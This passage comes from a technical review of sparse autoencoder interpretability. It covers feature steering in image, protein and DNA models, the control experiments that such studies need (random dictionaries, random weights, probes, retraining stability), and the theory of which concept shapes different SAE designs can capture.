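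The effect of changing a feature can vary greatly between blocks of the same model. Surkov and colleagues examined features active in one SDXL Turbo image, of a sloth professor in a tuxedo at a barbecue. In down.2.1, suppressing the features for light chains and umbrellas removed those objects. In up.0.0, six of the nine features they examined had the expected effect, and they think that many features in this block work only together with relevant features in other blocks. In mid.0, most features had a clear meaning, such as necks or the lower right of faces, but changing them had hardly any visible effect.

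A feature's name best predicts the effect of adding it when the addition is moderately strong and fits the picture, such as a texture on an existing surface or anime style in a cartoon. The name is a less reliable guide when the feature conflicts with the prompt, or when the edit comes at a denoising step that no longer affects that property. Removing a concept is harder, because other features may also represent it and the prompt may still include it. A stronger intervention can overcome this, but it is also more likely to make the concept disappear by damaging the image.

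## Interventions on protein and DNA models

When a model outputs a string of amino acids, researchers have to decide what counts as a successful intervention, whereas anyone can see whether adding a tiger-texture feature to a picture of a pirate worked. The easiest test is whether the model's predicted residues change. Software can also compute properties of a finished sequence, such as its average hydrophobicity (how strongly its residues avoid water), or search it for known motifs. Another model can predict the protein's structure or activity. The most convincing test is to make the protein and measure it in the laboratory.

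Simon and Zou measured predicted residues, and Parsan and colleagues measured predicted structures. In *Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models through Sparse Autoencoders*, Villegas Garcia and Ansuini (2025) searched for motifs. In *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models*, Hinjos and Urcelay (2026) used computed properties, motifs and predicted structures. Only Tsui, Talreja and Aghazadeh (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Low-N Protein Function Prediction and Design*, compared designs with laboratory measurements, using existing data for one protein.

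### Periodic glycines

Collagen has a glycine at every third residue. Simon and Zou found three features in layer 4 of ESM-2-8M that are active on the glycines in such repeats. They tested these features on a short sequence of methionine, glycine, two prolines, a hidden residue and two more prolines. When they raised the features on the glycine alone, to as much as twice the highest strength seen in natural proteins, the predicted probability of glycine rose both there and at the hidden residue three positions later.

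For comparison, steering three features that detect glycine in general (F1 scores of 0.86 to 0.995) raised the probability of glycine only at the steered position. Steering three arbitrary features also affected the hidden position less than steering the periodic features did. In a longer sequence with several hidden positions, the effect of the periodic features faded around the fifth.

Simon and Zou plot the size of these effects but don't state it in the text. The comparison with general glycine features is good evidence that the periodic features carry information about the repeat. However, in the short sequences they hid only the residue where a glycine would continue the repeat. Hiding a neighbouring residue instead would test whether the effect follows the three-residue pattern. Simon and Zou also caution that they tried only a few similar sequences.

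### Zinc fingers

Villegas Garcia and Ansuini tried to generate whole sequences containing a zinc finger, a small fold held together by a zinc ion. They trained an SAE on layer 3 of ESM-2-8M, with 3,200 features and an average of 18 active per residue. They steered the features that were active on the largest share of residues labelled as zinc fingers:

1. They started with a random sequence of 22 to 60 amino acids.
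2. They ran the model and changed the feature's strength from $z$ to $az + b$, keeping the part of the activation that the SAE had failed to reconstruct.
3. They drew a new amino acid at every position from the model's predictions.
4. They repeated this 100 times, each time starting from the latest sequence, and kept the sequence on which the feature was most active.

The experiment used 180 combinations of length, $a$ and $b$, with one sequence generated for each. An online tool found 24 zinc-finger matches when two features were steered together and 3 when only one was steered. It found none without steering or when steering a random feature or a random pair.

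The result for one feature could be chance. If three matches were equally likely to come from the steered or the unsteered set, all three would come from the steered set one time in eight. The result for two features is far too large to be chance, but at most 13% of the sequences had a match. The strength $b$ ranged from 0.1 to 200, so a narrower range might work more often.

### Changing a structure without changing the sequence

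ESMFold receives both a protein's sequence and ESM-2's activations for it, so Parsan and colleagues could change the activations while leaving the sequence alone. They chose a feature that correlates with hydrophobicity from a Matryoshka SAE on layer 36 of ESM2-3B. The SAE has 10,240 features, 20 of them active per residue. They steered the feature downwards on the protein myoglobin, at a strength of −0.275.

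The solvent-accessible surface area of the predicted structure grew by 31.5%, from 8,370 to 11,009 Å². The backbone moved by 2.76 Å, about as much as predictions typically change when ESMFold uses an SAE reconstruction. When Parsan and colleagues let the edit change the sequence as well, the surface area grew even more.

Steering ESMFold on myoglobin shows that information about hydrophobicity in the activations can influence the predicted structure even when the sequence contradicts it. The experiment does not design a new protein. Myoglobin's sequence and real surface are unchanged, so the steered prediction is presumably less accurate than the original.

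The control results are less clear. Steering the feature upwards should shrink the exposed surface or leave it roughly unchanged. At moderate strengths the surface changed by less than 3%, but at the highest strength it grew by 16%. Strong steering in either direction may therefore partly unfold the predicted structure, which would expose more surface.

Parsan and colleagues also steered four arbitrary features, and for three the surface didn't change. Editing the activations directly would normally shift the predicted coordinates at least slightly, so these controls probably tested the version in which the edit rewrites the sequence, and no predicted residue changed. If so, the fixed-sequence result still needs a comparison with random directions. That result also covers only one protein. Parsan and colleagues note that a linear probe or a smaller model might achieve the same effect.

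Two later studies work with structure more directly. *Structure, Not Sequence* (2026) trains SAEs on ESMFold's folding trunk, the part that turns ESM-2's activations into a structure, and controls for features that only reflect which amino acid is present. *FoldSAE* (2025) steers a model that generates protein backbones, and reports that it can change the proportions of helices and strands and the amount of exposed surface. Because the output is already a structure, software can measure these properties without a second model to predict the structure, but the measurements don't show whether a real protein would adopt the backbone.

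### Designs scored with laboratory data

Tsui and colleagues tried to improve the function of five proteins. For each of six sets of laboratory measurements, they fine-tuned ESM2-650M on related sequences and trained an SAE with 4,096 features on layer 24. They then trained a linear probe to predict function from the features, using only 24 measured variants. They steered the features with the largest probe weights by multiplying each by values from −3 to 3, and kept the 50 designs with the highest probe scores.

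For five of the six sets, a neural network trained on the measurements scored the designs. The sixth needed no such judge, because biologists had measured how well almost every combination of amino acids at four positions of protein G binds an antibody. The table shows the measured values for this set:

| Method | Average of 50 designs | Average of the best 10% | Best design |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE steering | 0.67 | 2.70 | 3.89 |
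| Random mutations | 0.33 | 2.27 | 3.61 |
| Search using a probe on ESM-2's outputs | 0.15 | 1.13 | 1.69 |
| Search using a probe on layer 24 | 0.08 | 0.81 | 1.69 |

SAE steering did best, but random mutations came second and clearly beat both searches that didn't use an SAE. Outperforming those searches is therefore weak evidence that the SAE features helped. If the designs are independent, the averages for SAE steering and random mutations differ by about two standard errors, so steering's advantage over random mutations could be real but isn't well established.

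The source of any advantage is also unclear. The probe's predictions correlated with the measurements at only 0.15 on this dataset, so the probe was a poor guide to which features to steer. Tsui and colleagues also passed the SAE's reconstruction through the model without adding back the reconstruction error, so some mutations may come from that error. Some may also come from ESM-2's general tendency to produce plausible proteins. Generating designs from the reconstruction without changing any feature would help separate these explanations.

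SAE steering produced the best design in five of the six datasets. Tsui and colleagues found it hard to design good proteins more than five mutations from the original using one feature, and they call for new laboratory tests. *Sparse Autoencoders in Protein Engineering Campaigns* (Boxo Corominas, Stocco and Ferruz, 2025) applies steering to enzymes and reports that fixing or removing selected features increased the enzymes' activity, which was again estimated by a model.

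### Keeping edited activations normal

As in image generators, steering can push an activation outside its normal range. Hinjos and Urcelay tried to correct this with a generative latent prior, a diffusion model that generates activations instead of images. They trained it on 500 million activations from layer 4 of ESM-2-8M. To correct an edited activation $h$, they mix it with random noise $\epsilon$,

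$$h_t = (1-t)h + t\epsilon,$$

and let the prior remove the noise in 20 steps. The result should look like a normal activation while keeping most of the intended change. They used $t = 0.7$ for steering properties and 0.5 for steering SAE features.

The prior's loss indicates how unusual an activation is. It was 0.87 for real activations, 1.74 after the strongest steering and 0.94 after correction. This test is partly circular because the same network produces both the correction and the loss used to evaluate it.

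Hinjos and Urcelay first steered without an SAE, using the difference between the average activations of proteins with high and low values of a property. At medium strength, the average change in hydrophobicity differed between upward and downward steering by 0.08 without correction, which could be chance. With correction, the difference was 1.58, about 3.5 standard deviations of the natural variation. Correction also strengthened the effects on charge and on a computed measure of instability.

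They then steered four of Simon and Zou's SAE features, each chosen as the best match for a different structure. Each result below comes from 100 sequences. The strongest steering setting was 5 for the first three features and 8 for the zinc finger, on a scale where natural proteins reach about 1.

| Target and measure | Not steered | Not steered, corrected | Strongest steering | Strongest steering, corrected |
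|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helix, share of residues | 54% | 77% | 72% | 75% |
| Beta strand, share of residues | 0.1% | 0.2% | 11.0% | 6.0% |
| Coiled coil, share of sequences detected | 0% | 0% | 6% | 33% |
| Zinc finger, share of sequences with any partial match | 65% | 67% | 91% | 93% |

Hinjos and Urcelay count only the helix as a success, and most of that gain came from the correction. Correction alone raised the share of helix to 77%, and correction with steering gave 75% to 80%. Selection may also explain part of the gain from steering without correction. With steering, they kept whichever of 100 attempts activated the feature most, but without it they kept the last attempt. Choosing the unsteered sequences in the same way would show how much steering contributes.

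The coiled-coil result is misleading because the detection software misclassified long single helices as coiled coils. No sequence contained a complete zinc finger, although the steered feature had detected real ones with an F1 of 0.907, which shows that a feature can be excellent for detection and still work poorly for steering. This doesn't directly contradict Villegas Garcia and Ansuini, who steered a different SAE, got most of their matches with two features and refined each sequence over many rounds.

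Hinjos and Urcelay suggest that steering changes which amino acids appear without arranging them relative to one another. A helix depends mostly on nearby residues, so a change in composition can be enough to produce one. A zinc finger needs two cysteines and two histidines at suitable distances, and a beta sheet needs separate strands to pair. Average hydrophobicity requires no arrangement, so the better results for properties don't show that SAE directions are worse than directions computed as differences between averages.

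### Whether the steered proteins would fold

Hinjos and Urcelay also folded their sequences with ESMFold, which scores confidence in the overall fold from 0 to 1. The natural proteins they started from for property steering had average scores between 0.37 and 0.65, depending on the group. After the generation procedure, the averages fell to between 0.23 and 0.32, even without steering or correction.

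Most of the damage came from redrawing the protein's residues. The procedure redraws 10% of them in each of 30 rounds, so about 96% are redrawn at least once. Confidence stayed near its natural level only when the procedure redrew no more than about 15% of the residues.

A more careful search that replaced a fixed number of residues did less damage but also had less effect. With 5 replacements, average confidence was 0.49, and the difference in hydrophobicity between steering up and steering down was 0.07. With 50 replacements, confidence was 0.41 and the difference was 0.51. The original procedure gave 0.29 and 3.99. The correction didn't solve this problem, because ESM-2 computes new activations from each new sequence. The finished proteins' activations were no more normal with the correction than without it.

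### DNA models

Steering with SAE features seems to be much less developed for DNA. The CRISPR edits by Brixi and colleagues, the binding-site matches in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models* and the regressions in *Genome-Factory* show what features respond to, but not whether changing a feature would make a model generate a different sequence.

Researchers can also control DNA generation without SAEs. *GENERator* (2025) describes a DNA model fine-tuned to write regulatory sequences with high, medium or low activity, depending on the prompt. The model generated about 40,000 candidates, and a second fine-tuned version ranked them by predicted activity. An earlier project fine-tuned Evo on CRISPR systems, generated more than two million sequences and then screened them. Laboratory tests confirmed that some designs worked. SAE steering would have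 to be compared with methods like these.

### How the evidence compares with images

The evidence from images is stronger, mainly because people can check the results by looking at them. Image studies also use models such as CLIP for scoring, but a viewer can see when an edit removed a church by ruining the whole picture. A broken protein sequence looks much like a working one, and when software mistakes a long helix for a coiled coil, someone has to inspect the structures to catch the error.

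ESMFold's evaluations can also share the steered model's errors, because ESMFold relies on ESM2-3B, which belongs to the same family as the model that produced many of these sequences. High confidence from ESMFold is therefore weaker evidence than agreement from an unrelated method, and neither can replace a laboratory test.

Protein studies have some advantages over image studies. Software can calculate a protein's average hydrophobicity exactly, but not how much a picture looks like a cartoon. Researchers can also use existing laboratory datasets to test effects without new experiments, as they did for protein G. So far, the effects that most clearly match a feature's name involve simple repeats or the overall mix of amino acids. There is much less evidence that steering one feature can produce a particular fold or a protein that works better.

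## Controls: random dictionaries, raw neurons, probes and retraining

A feature can match a label, have a good written description and even steer a model without reflecting anything the model learned. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, almost any label will match some of them by chance, and other features may only repeat the input. Controls test for this by replacing the learned dictionary, the trained model, the SAE itself or the training run, one at a time.

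### Random dictionaries

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on the language model Gemma-2-2B while keeping part of each SAE at or near its random starting values. Each SAE had 73,728 features, about 160 of them active at a time, and reconstructed activations of 2,304 numbers. In the frozen-decoder version, each feature's direction stayed random, but the encoder still learned when to activate the feature. In the frozen-encoder version, the directions used to determine when features activate stayed random, and training adjusted only the activation threshold and the decoder. In the "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction could move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting direction had to stay at 0.8 or above.

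| BatchTopK SAE, layer 12 | Explained variance | Probe on one feature | Probe on five features | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The probes use the most informative features to detect concepts such as a text's sentiment. The editing score measures whether swapping feature strengths can change one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others.

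The SAE with a frozen decoder explains half as much variance as the trained SAE but comes close to it on single-feature probing, keeping about three quarters of its advantage over the 0.50 expected from guessing. The probing result is less surprising because probes read feature strengths, which come from the encoder, and that encoder was trained. Freezing the encoder is a harder test, and the SAE then keeps about 60% of the advantage.

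The soft-frozen version is a weaker control than it looks because its directions can still move towards concepts. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its random start can have a cosine of $\sqrt{1-0.8^2} = 0.6$ with almost any concept's direction, whereas a random direction's cosine is typically about 0.02. The soft-frozen description score of 0.88, against 0.90 for the trained SAE, therefore doesn't show that learned directions are unnecessary.

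Across two language models and three layers, fully trained SAEs did significantly better than the frozen versions in 21 of 30 comparisons on single-feature probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Learning the dictionary usually helps, but a good score on these tests is weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own concepts.

A rough calculation shows how much variance a random dictionary explains with no training at all. Take $n$ random directions in $d$ dimensions and use the $k$ with the largest dot products with the centred activation. If the activation has length one, the squares of those dot products add up to about

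$$S = \frac{k}{d}\left(1 + \frac{n}{k}\, t\,\varphi(t)\right), \qquad t = \Phi^{-1}\left(1 - \frac{k}{n}\right),$$

where $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution and $\Phi$ its cumulative distribution function. Adding up the chosen directions in proportion to their dot products, and scaling the sum as well as possible, explains a share $S/(1+S)$ of the variance. For the Gemma SAE this gives 41%, almost what the frozen decoder achieved. The next table applies the formula to SAEs from earlier sections:

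| SAE | Features | Active | Dimensions | Random dictionary (calculated) | Trained SAE (measured) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 73,728 | 160 | 2,304 | 41% | 85% |
| CLIP, TopK, layer 6 | 49,152 | 64 | 768 | 48% | 78% |
| ESM-2-8M, layer 4 | 10,240 | 252 | 320 | 82% | 92% |
| Geneformer | 4,608 | 32 | 1,152 | 18% | 82% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 10,240 | 20 | 1,280 | 14% | 60% |

ESM-2-8M's 92% is the highest score in the table but also the closest to chance, while Stable Diffusion XL's 60% is far above chance. Beating a random dictionary is still a weak test, because an SAE can do so just by learning the few directions along which activations vary most.

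For images, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs on four layers of CLIP with untrained ones of the same shape. They inspected images that activated rarely active features at four levels of strength, without scoring them. Some trained features at layers 3 and 9 were clearer, but many at layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous, so the difference was not consistently sharp. Klotz and colleagues found that scores based on label matching and edited images distinguished trained from untrained SAEs on CLIP, while several other measures didn't.

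Annotation matches also distinguish trained from untrained dictionaries for proteins. In *RumiFold*, the trained dictionary had many more matches, mostly from features that detect protein families or domains, which random directions are unlikely to do.

### Models with random weights

Even a well-trained SAE may describe the data rather than anything the model has learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training SAEs on Pythia language models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model described 100 features from each SAE, then used the descriptions to judge whether highlighted words in new texts activated the feature.

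In many settings, the random models' features scored about as well as the trained models' features. The gap was wider for the smallest models, which fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that description scores could distinguish trained from random one-layer models. As a further control, Heap and colleagues gave the trained model a new random vector every time a word appeared, and scores fell to nearly chance.

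Random models may do so well because a given word always enters the model as the same vector, and random layers preserve much of that information. An SAE can therefore find an easily described feature for the word "average" in a model that has learned nothing. Trained models have more complex features, with those in later layers active on a wider range of words, while features in random models stayed tied to one or a few.

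Simon and Zou found the same division in proteins. They shuffled the values within each of ESM-2-8M's weight matrices and trained new SAEs on the shuffled model. No feature matched any of the Swiss-Prot concepts they tested, such as domains and binding sites, but hundreds were strongly associated with a single amino acid. They tried six training settings per layer on the shuffled model and 20 on the real one, but that difference is very unlikely to explain why every match disappeared.

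Features that mostly identify the input are therefore weak evidence of learning. Examples include the HyenaDNA feature for cytosines and many of the Boltz-1 features that passed the intruder test. HyenaDNA's binding-site features are harder to judge, because random convolutions also mix neighbouring bases, so an untrained model might yield features for some short patterns. A random vision transformer would presumably preserve the colour and brightness of patches too, but it probably could not produce a feature that links the Brazilian flag to Rio de Janeiro.

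The result may also depend on the data. Heap and colleagues cite a study of transformers trained on chess games, in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones. They suggest that, unlike most words, useful chess concepts such as a knight attacking two pieces at once need not be rare.

### Neurons and linear probes

SAE features can be real and learned but still no more useful than simpler tools. Researchers usually compare them with a linear probe trained on the raw activations. An SAE computes its features from those activations, so it can't add information. It could still make a concept easier to find when labelled examples are scarce or unreliable, because one feature might already represent that concept.

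Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested SAE probes on 113 text classification tasks with Gemma-2-9B. Each probe used the 16 or 128 features whose average strengths differed most between the two classes. They added these probes to five standard methods and, for each task, chose the method that did best on validation data. With plenty of data, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance was slightly lower than with the standard methods alone. SAE probes also gave no average gain with few examples, unbalanced classes or wrong labels. When the test texts differed from the training texts, for example by being in another language, logistic regression on the raw activations usually generalised better.

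SAE probes have readable inputs, which Kantamneni and colleagues used to look for spurious patterns and labelling errors in the datasets. They then got similar results with simple methods without an SAE. All of these tasks start from a concept that someone has already labelled, so they don't test whether SAEs can reveal concepts nobody thought to look for.

Results on images are similar. Klotz and colleagues found that even groups of SAE features detected labelled attributes less well than a linear probe. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs with older methods that also need no labels. They made collages of four objects, drawn from sets of 9 to 20, and gave each method one feature per possible object. They measured how accurately the best feature for each object indicated whether that object was present. On DINOv2, a TopK SAE scored 81.4%, compared with 79.8%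 for principal component analysis, 80.9% for independent component analysis and 83.0% for a form of matrix factorisation.

Always answering "absent" would score between 56% and 80%, depending on the number of objects, so none of these results is impressive. The test also didn't allow SAEs to use a large dictionary, which is supposed to be their strength. On ordinary photographs, SAEs reconstructed DINOv2's activations much better than matrix factorisation did at the same sparsity.

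For proteins, how SAE features compare with neurons depends on which neurons researchers test. Simon and Zou treated the entries of the activation vector as neurons and found that far fewer of them than SAE features matched a concept. Their method counted a neuron as active only at the high end of its range, so it would miss a neuron that marks a concept with a low value. Hinjos and Urcelay also tested the neurons inside ESM-2's MLPs. In the 8-million-parameter model, these averaged 0.694 on four structural concepts, compared with 0.656 for SAE features and 0.646 for entries of the activation vector. In the 650-million-parameter model, SAE features came last, at 0.604. Four concepts are too few to establish a general ranking, but the result weakens the assumption that SAE features always beat neurons.

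Adams and colleagues trained linear probes on SAE features of ESM-2 to find which ones predict properties such as a protein's stability at high temperatures. A biologist can then examine the features with the largest probe weights. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* (2026) reports that SAE features from a model fine-tuned on small antibody fragments predicted melting temperature as well as the original representation did, so the SAE made the prediction easier to inspect without making it more accurate.

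Hu and colleagues also tested whether ESMC's features generalise to new kinds of enzymes. They left out one narrow enzyme class at a time and predicted which of seven broad classes it belonged to. Predictions from the features were right in 47.7% of cases, compared with 26.6% for predictions from three-letter pieces of the sequence. Always choosing the largest class would be right for about 23% of their full set of enzymes, which is a higher baseline than the 14.3% for random guessing that Hu and colleagues use.

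None of this shows that the SAE contributes anything, because Hu and colleagues compared its features only with methods that use the sequence directly. The missing control is a linear probe on ESMC's 2,560 raw activation values.

For DNA, Lindsey and colleagues compared Evo 2's prophage feature with a neural network trained on the same model's activations. The feature scored lower than the network, which could combine all the activations and learn from labels.

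### Retraining the dictionary

Researchers name individual features, publish atlases of them and use them to propose new biology. If retraining the autoencoder produces different features, such an atlas partly describes one training run rather than the model being studied.

Fel and colleagues measured this by pairing up the features of two dictionaries, one to one, so that the paired directions are as similar as possible. For dictionaries of $n$ features with directions $v_i$ and $v'_i$, the stability is the average cosine under the best pairing $\pi$:

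$$\text{stability} = \max_{\pi}\; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \cos\big(v_i,\, v'_{\pi(i)}\big).$$

They trained each kind of dictionary on DINOv2 four times, changing only the random seed. The dictionaries in this table had 2,000 features:

| Method | Stability | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU SAE | 0.710 | 83.9% |
| TopK SAE | 0.542 | 89.5% |
| JumpReLU SAE | 0.539 | 89.9% |
| Semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation | 0.925 | 67.4% |
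| Convex matrix factorisation | 0.933 | 55.5% |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 0.927 | 89.3% |

Fel and colleagues interpret a stability of about 0.5, as a first approximation, to mean that half the features return in another run and half are new. The average would be the same if every feature came back rotated by 57 degrees, so it can't distinguish the two cases. In one example, the second most important feature for recognising rabbits had no close counterpart in another run, and its best match had a cosine similarity of 0.58.

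Their remedy, the archetypal SAE, builds every feature from real data. They first group the activations into 32,000 clusters and store the cluster centres as the rows of a matrix $C$. The dictionary is then

$$D = WC, \qquad W_{ij} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_j W_{ij} = 1.$$

Each row of $D$ is one feature's direction, and the conditions on $W$ make it a weighted average of cluster centres. Suppose there are only two centres, $(4,0)$ and $(0,2)$. Equal weights give the feature $(2,1)$, and other weights give other points on the line between the centres. No choice of weights gives $(-1,0)$, because no data lie in that direction. An ordinary SAE has no such restriction, so some of its features may point in directions where none of the model's activations lie.

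The strict version limits reconstruction because the cluster centres don't include the most extreme activations. The relaxed version therefore uses $D = WC + \Lambda$, where $\Lambda$ is a learned correction that is kept small. It explains only 0.2 percentage points less variance than the TopK SAE, while stability rises from 0.542 to 0.927.

Part of this gain may come from a shared starting point. In Fel and colleagues' pseudocode, $W$ begins as an identity matrix and $\Lambda$ as zero, so each feature starts at a cluster centre. If the four runs used the same centres in the same order, their dictionaries were identical before training. This could matter a lot, because Korznikov and colleagues found that the decoder directions of a language-model SAE were still close to their starting values when reconstruction had nearly stopped improving. Starting an ordinary TopK SAE from the same cluster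 centres in every run would show how much the constraint itself contributes.

Archetypal features are also more similar to one another, which makes it easier to find a good match for each. But they improved on other tests too. In the collage test, the relaxed version scored 94.5% on DINOv2. Fel and colleagues also measured how closely the best feature for each class aligned with a classifier's direction for that class. For a vision transformer with 32,000 features, the average alignment was 0.50 for the loosest relaxed version and 0.29 for the TopK SAE. Classifiers' directions often lie close to the average activation of a class, which probably gives features built from averages an advantage.

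Features that don't reappear across training runs can still belong to a structure that does. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in another run. Stable features carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while unstable ones mattered little individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in text. But the unstable features lay in low-dimensional subspaces that recurred across runs. For example, if a model represents something in a plane, one run might learn two perpendicular directions in that plane and another might learn the same pair rotated by 45 degrees. Both runs would have found the same plane, but their best-matching features would have a cosine similarity of only 0.71.

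Stability also depends on the amount of training data. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2026), Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations with ones trained on 500 million, using the language models Gemma-2-2B, Pythia-160M and Qwen3-8B. They counted a feature as reproduced if its encoder and decoder directions both matched those of the same reference feature with a cosine above 0.7. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma, the share of features reproduced rose from 2% with 5 million activations to 17% with 25 million and 29% with 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 25 million, so it can't be used to judge whether the features have stabilized.

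Even these shares may be too high. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the matching features have the same index number in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless the SAEs started from the same random weights. Fully independent runs might agree less.

### Which controls are missing

The table summarises the comparisons for each kind of model. "Open" means that the studies discussed so far don't answer the question.

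| Model | Random dictionary | Random weights | Simpler tools | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Close on several scores | Similar description scores, simpler features | No consistent gain over probes | Many features change |
| Image encoders | Clearly worse on labels and edits, not on every score | Open | Probes detect labelled concepts better | Unstable without a constraint |
| Image generators | Open | Open | Better edits than neurons, weaker than dense directions | Open |
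| Proteins | Far fewer matched features | Only amino-acid features remain | Mixed results against neurons | Open |
| DNA | Open | Open | Below a neural network for prophages | Open |
| Gene activity | Open | Open | Similar to older methods on simulated data | Open |

Retraining is the most important missing control for the biological models. If a feature matches a known binding site, the database gives it some support even if it appears in only one run. Researchers have no such support when they propose an unmatched feature as undiscovered biology. Checking whether that feature reappears in a second dictionary would cost far less than testing it in a laboratory.

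## Theory and synthetic tests of the shape of concepts

Assumption 8 is that a concept is one direction, and that the strength along it shows how much of the concept is present. This suits a property that comes in degrees, such as redness, but not an angle. An edge rotated by 180° looks the same, so a natural code for its angle $\theta$ is a point on a circle, $(\cos 2\theta, \sin 2\theta)$. The first coordinate is 0 for edges at both 45° and 135°, so a single direction can fail to distinguish the two diagonals.

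Other quantities fit the assumption poorly, for different reasons. An object's position in an image takes two numbers to describe. Fel and colleagues found that information about a patch's position shrinks to a plane in DINOv2's final layers. Depth takes only one number, but every patch has some depth, so a feature for it would always be active. Each residue in a protein helix sits further along the axis than the previous one and is rotated about 100° from it, so a natural code would be a spiral.

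In *From Flat to Hierarchical*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) describe three conditions that the linear representation hypothesis includes beyond each concept having a direction: there are many more concepts than dimensions, their directions are nearly perpendicular, and few concepts are active at once. Chiaburu and colleagues add that a dictionary can meet all three conditions and still not make sense to people.

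### What each kind of SAE can detect

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, argue that each SAE design can isolate only concepts of a certain shape. ReLU and JumpReLU features are each active on one side of a flat boundary (for ReLU, where $w \cdot x + b > 0$). A TopK feature is active where its dot product is among the $k$ largest. Lengthening the centred activation doesn't change that ranking, so the feature covers the same range of angles at every distance from the centre.

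They tested this on six round clusters of points in a plane, 60° apart and alternately 1 and 3 units from the centre. If one near cluster is at $(1, 0)$, it lies inside the triangle formed by the far clusters at about $(1.5, 2.6)$, $(1.5, -2.6)$ and $(-3, 0)$. Any half-plane that contains the near cluster therefore also contains at least one far cluster. A ReLU feature that is active wherever the first coordinate exceeds 0.5 covers the near cluster and two far ones, so it detects the near cluster with a recall of 1, a precision of 1/3 and an F1 of 0.5.

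A TopK SAE with $k = 1$ and one feature pointing at each cluster can separate all six. At $(1, 0)$, the correct feature has a dot product of 1 and its neighbours have 0.5. At $(1.5, 2.6)$, the values are 3 and 1.5. This SAE would fail only if two concepts lay in the same direction at different distances.

In the experiment, the best ReLU and JumpReLU features reached an F1 of 1 on a far cluster but never more than 0.5 on a near one. A boundary that included only one far cluster besides the near one would have scored 0.67, so training didn't find the best boundary available. TopK had middling scores on both, possibly because Hindupur and colleagues used a $k$ of at least 4 on two-dimensional data.

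The problem is also easy to construct in two dimensions. In five or more, a flat boundary can separate any one of six small clusters in general position from the others. Real activations have hundreds of dimensions, so although the example shows that a ReLU feature cannot capture some concepts, it does not show how often this happens.

TopK's weakness is that it uses the same number of features for every input. Hindupur and colleagues made five clusters that varied in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 directions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when $k$ exceeded its number of directions, while ReLU and JumpReLU used more features for the more complicated clusters. They did not test BatchTopK, but it should suffer less because it can also use more features for some inputs than for others.

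They then designed an SAE, SpaDE, that measures distances instead of dot products:

$$z = \text{Sparsemax}\big(-\lambda \lVert x - w_i \rVert^2\big).$$

Each $w_i$ is a point in activation space, and sparsemax turns the scores into strengths that add up to 1, most of them zero. SpaDE scored a perfect F1 on both kinds of cluster. On DINOv2 activations for ten ImageNet classes, its features matched the classes better than those of the other three designs, with a perfect F1 for a few classes, such as French horns. These SAEs had only 200 features for 768-dimensional activations, so the result is weak evidence about large dictionaries.

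SpaDE also has a serious drawback. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained it on the language model Llama-3.1-8B, where it explained about 62% of the variance, compared with at least 84% for the standard designs. They also prove that SAEs built from points can't separate concepts that add together. With ten colours and ten textures, an SAE built from directions can represent every combination using 20 features, while one built from points needs a point for each of the 100 combinations, and none of them represents a colour separately from a texture.

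### Picking features one at a time

Costa and colleagues kept directions but changed how the encoder chooses among them. Their SAE uses matching pursuit, an older algorithm from signal processing:

1. Subtract the bias from the activation. The result is the first residual, $r$.
2. Calculate $r \cdot v_i$ for every feature and pick the feature with the largest value.
3. Add that value to the feature's strength, and subtract $(r \cdot v_i)\,v_i$ from the residual.
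4. Repeat for a set number of steps, or until the residual is small.

Matching pursuit helps with nested concepts. Suppose a dictionary has the features bird $(1, 0, 0)$, mammal $(0.8, 0.6, 0)$ and sparrow $(0, 0, 1)$. Bird and mammal overlap, while sparrow adds a detail perpendicular to both. A picture of a sparrow has the activation $(3, 0, 1)$, which is three times bird plus sparrow. If the encoder's rows equal these directions, the dot products are 3, 2.4 and 1, so TopK with $k = 2$ picks bird and mammal. Matching pursuit picks bird first and subtracts three times its direction, leaving $(0, 0, 1)$. The dot product for mammal is now 0, so it picks sparrow next and reconstructs the activation exactly.

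A one-pass encoder could avoid this mistake by learning rows that differ from the directions, but it can't do so for every overlapping pair once there are many more features than dimensions.

Costa and colleagues use the term "conditional orthogonality" for an arrangement in which concepts on different levels of a hierarchy are perpendicular, while those on the same level may overlap. They tested it with 20 artificial concepts in 20 dimensions. Eleven were top-level concepts, and three of these had three children each. A child could be present only if its parent was.

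ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs merged each child with its parent, which is known as feature absorption. Sparsity encourages this because a single "bird and sparrow" feature means fewer active features than two separate ones. Matryoshka SAEs sometimes avoided absorption but pushed siblings' directions apart. Matching pursuit recovered the whole dictionary when siblings had a correlation of 0 or 0.3. At 0.6 it recovered their overlap only partly, and at 0.9 it kept the hierarchy but lost the overlap.

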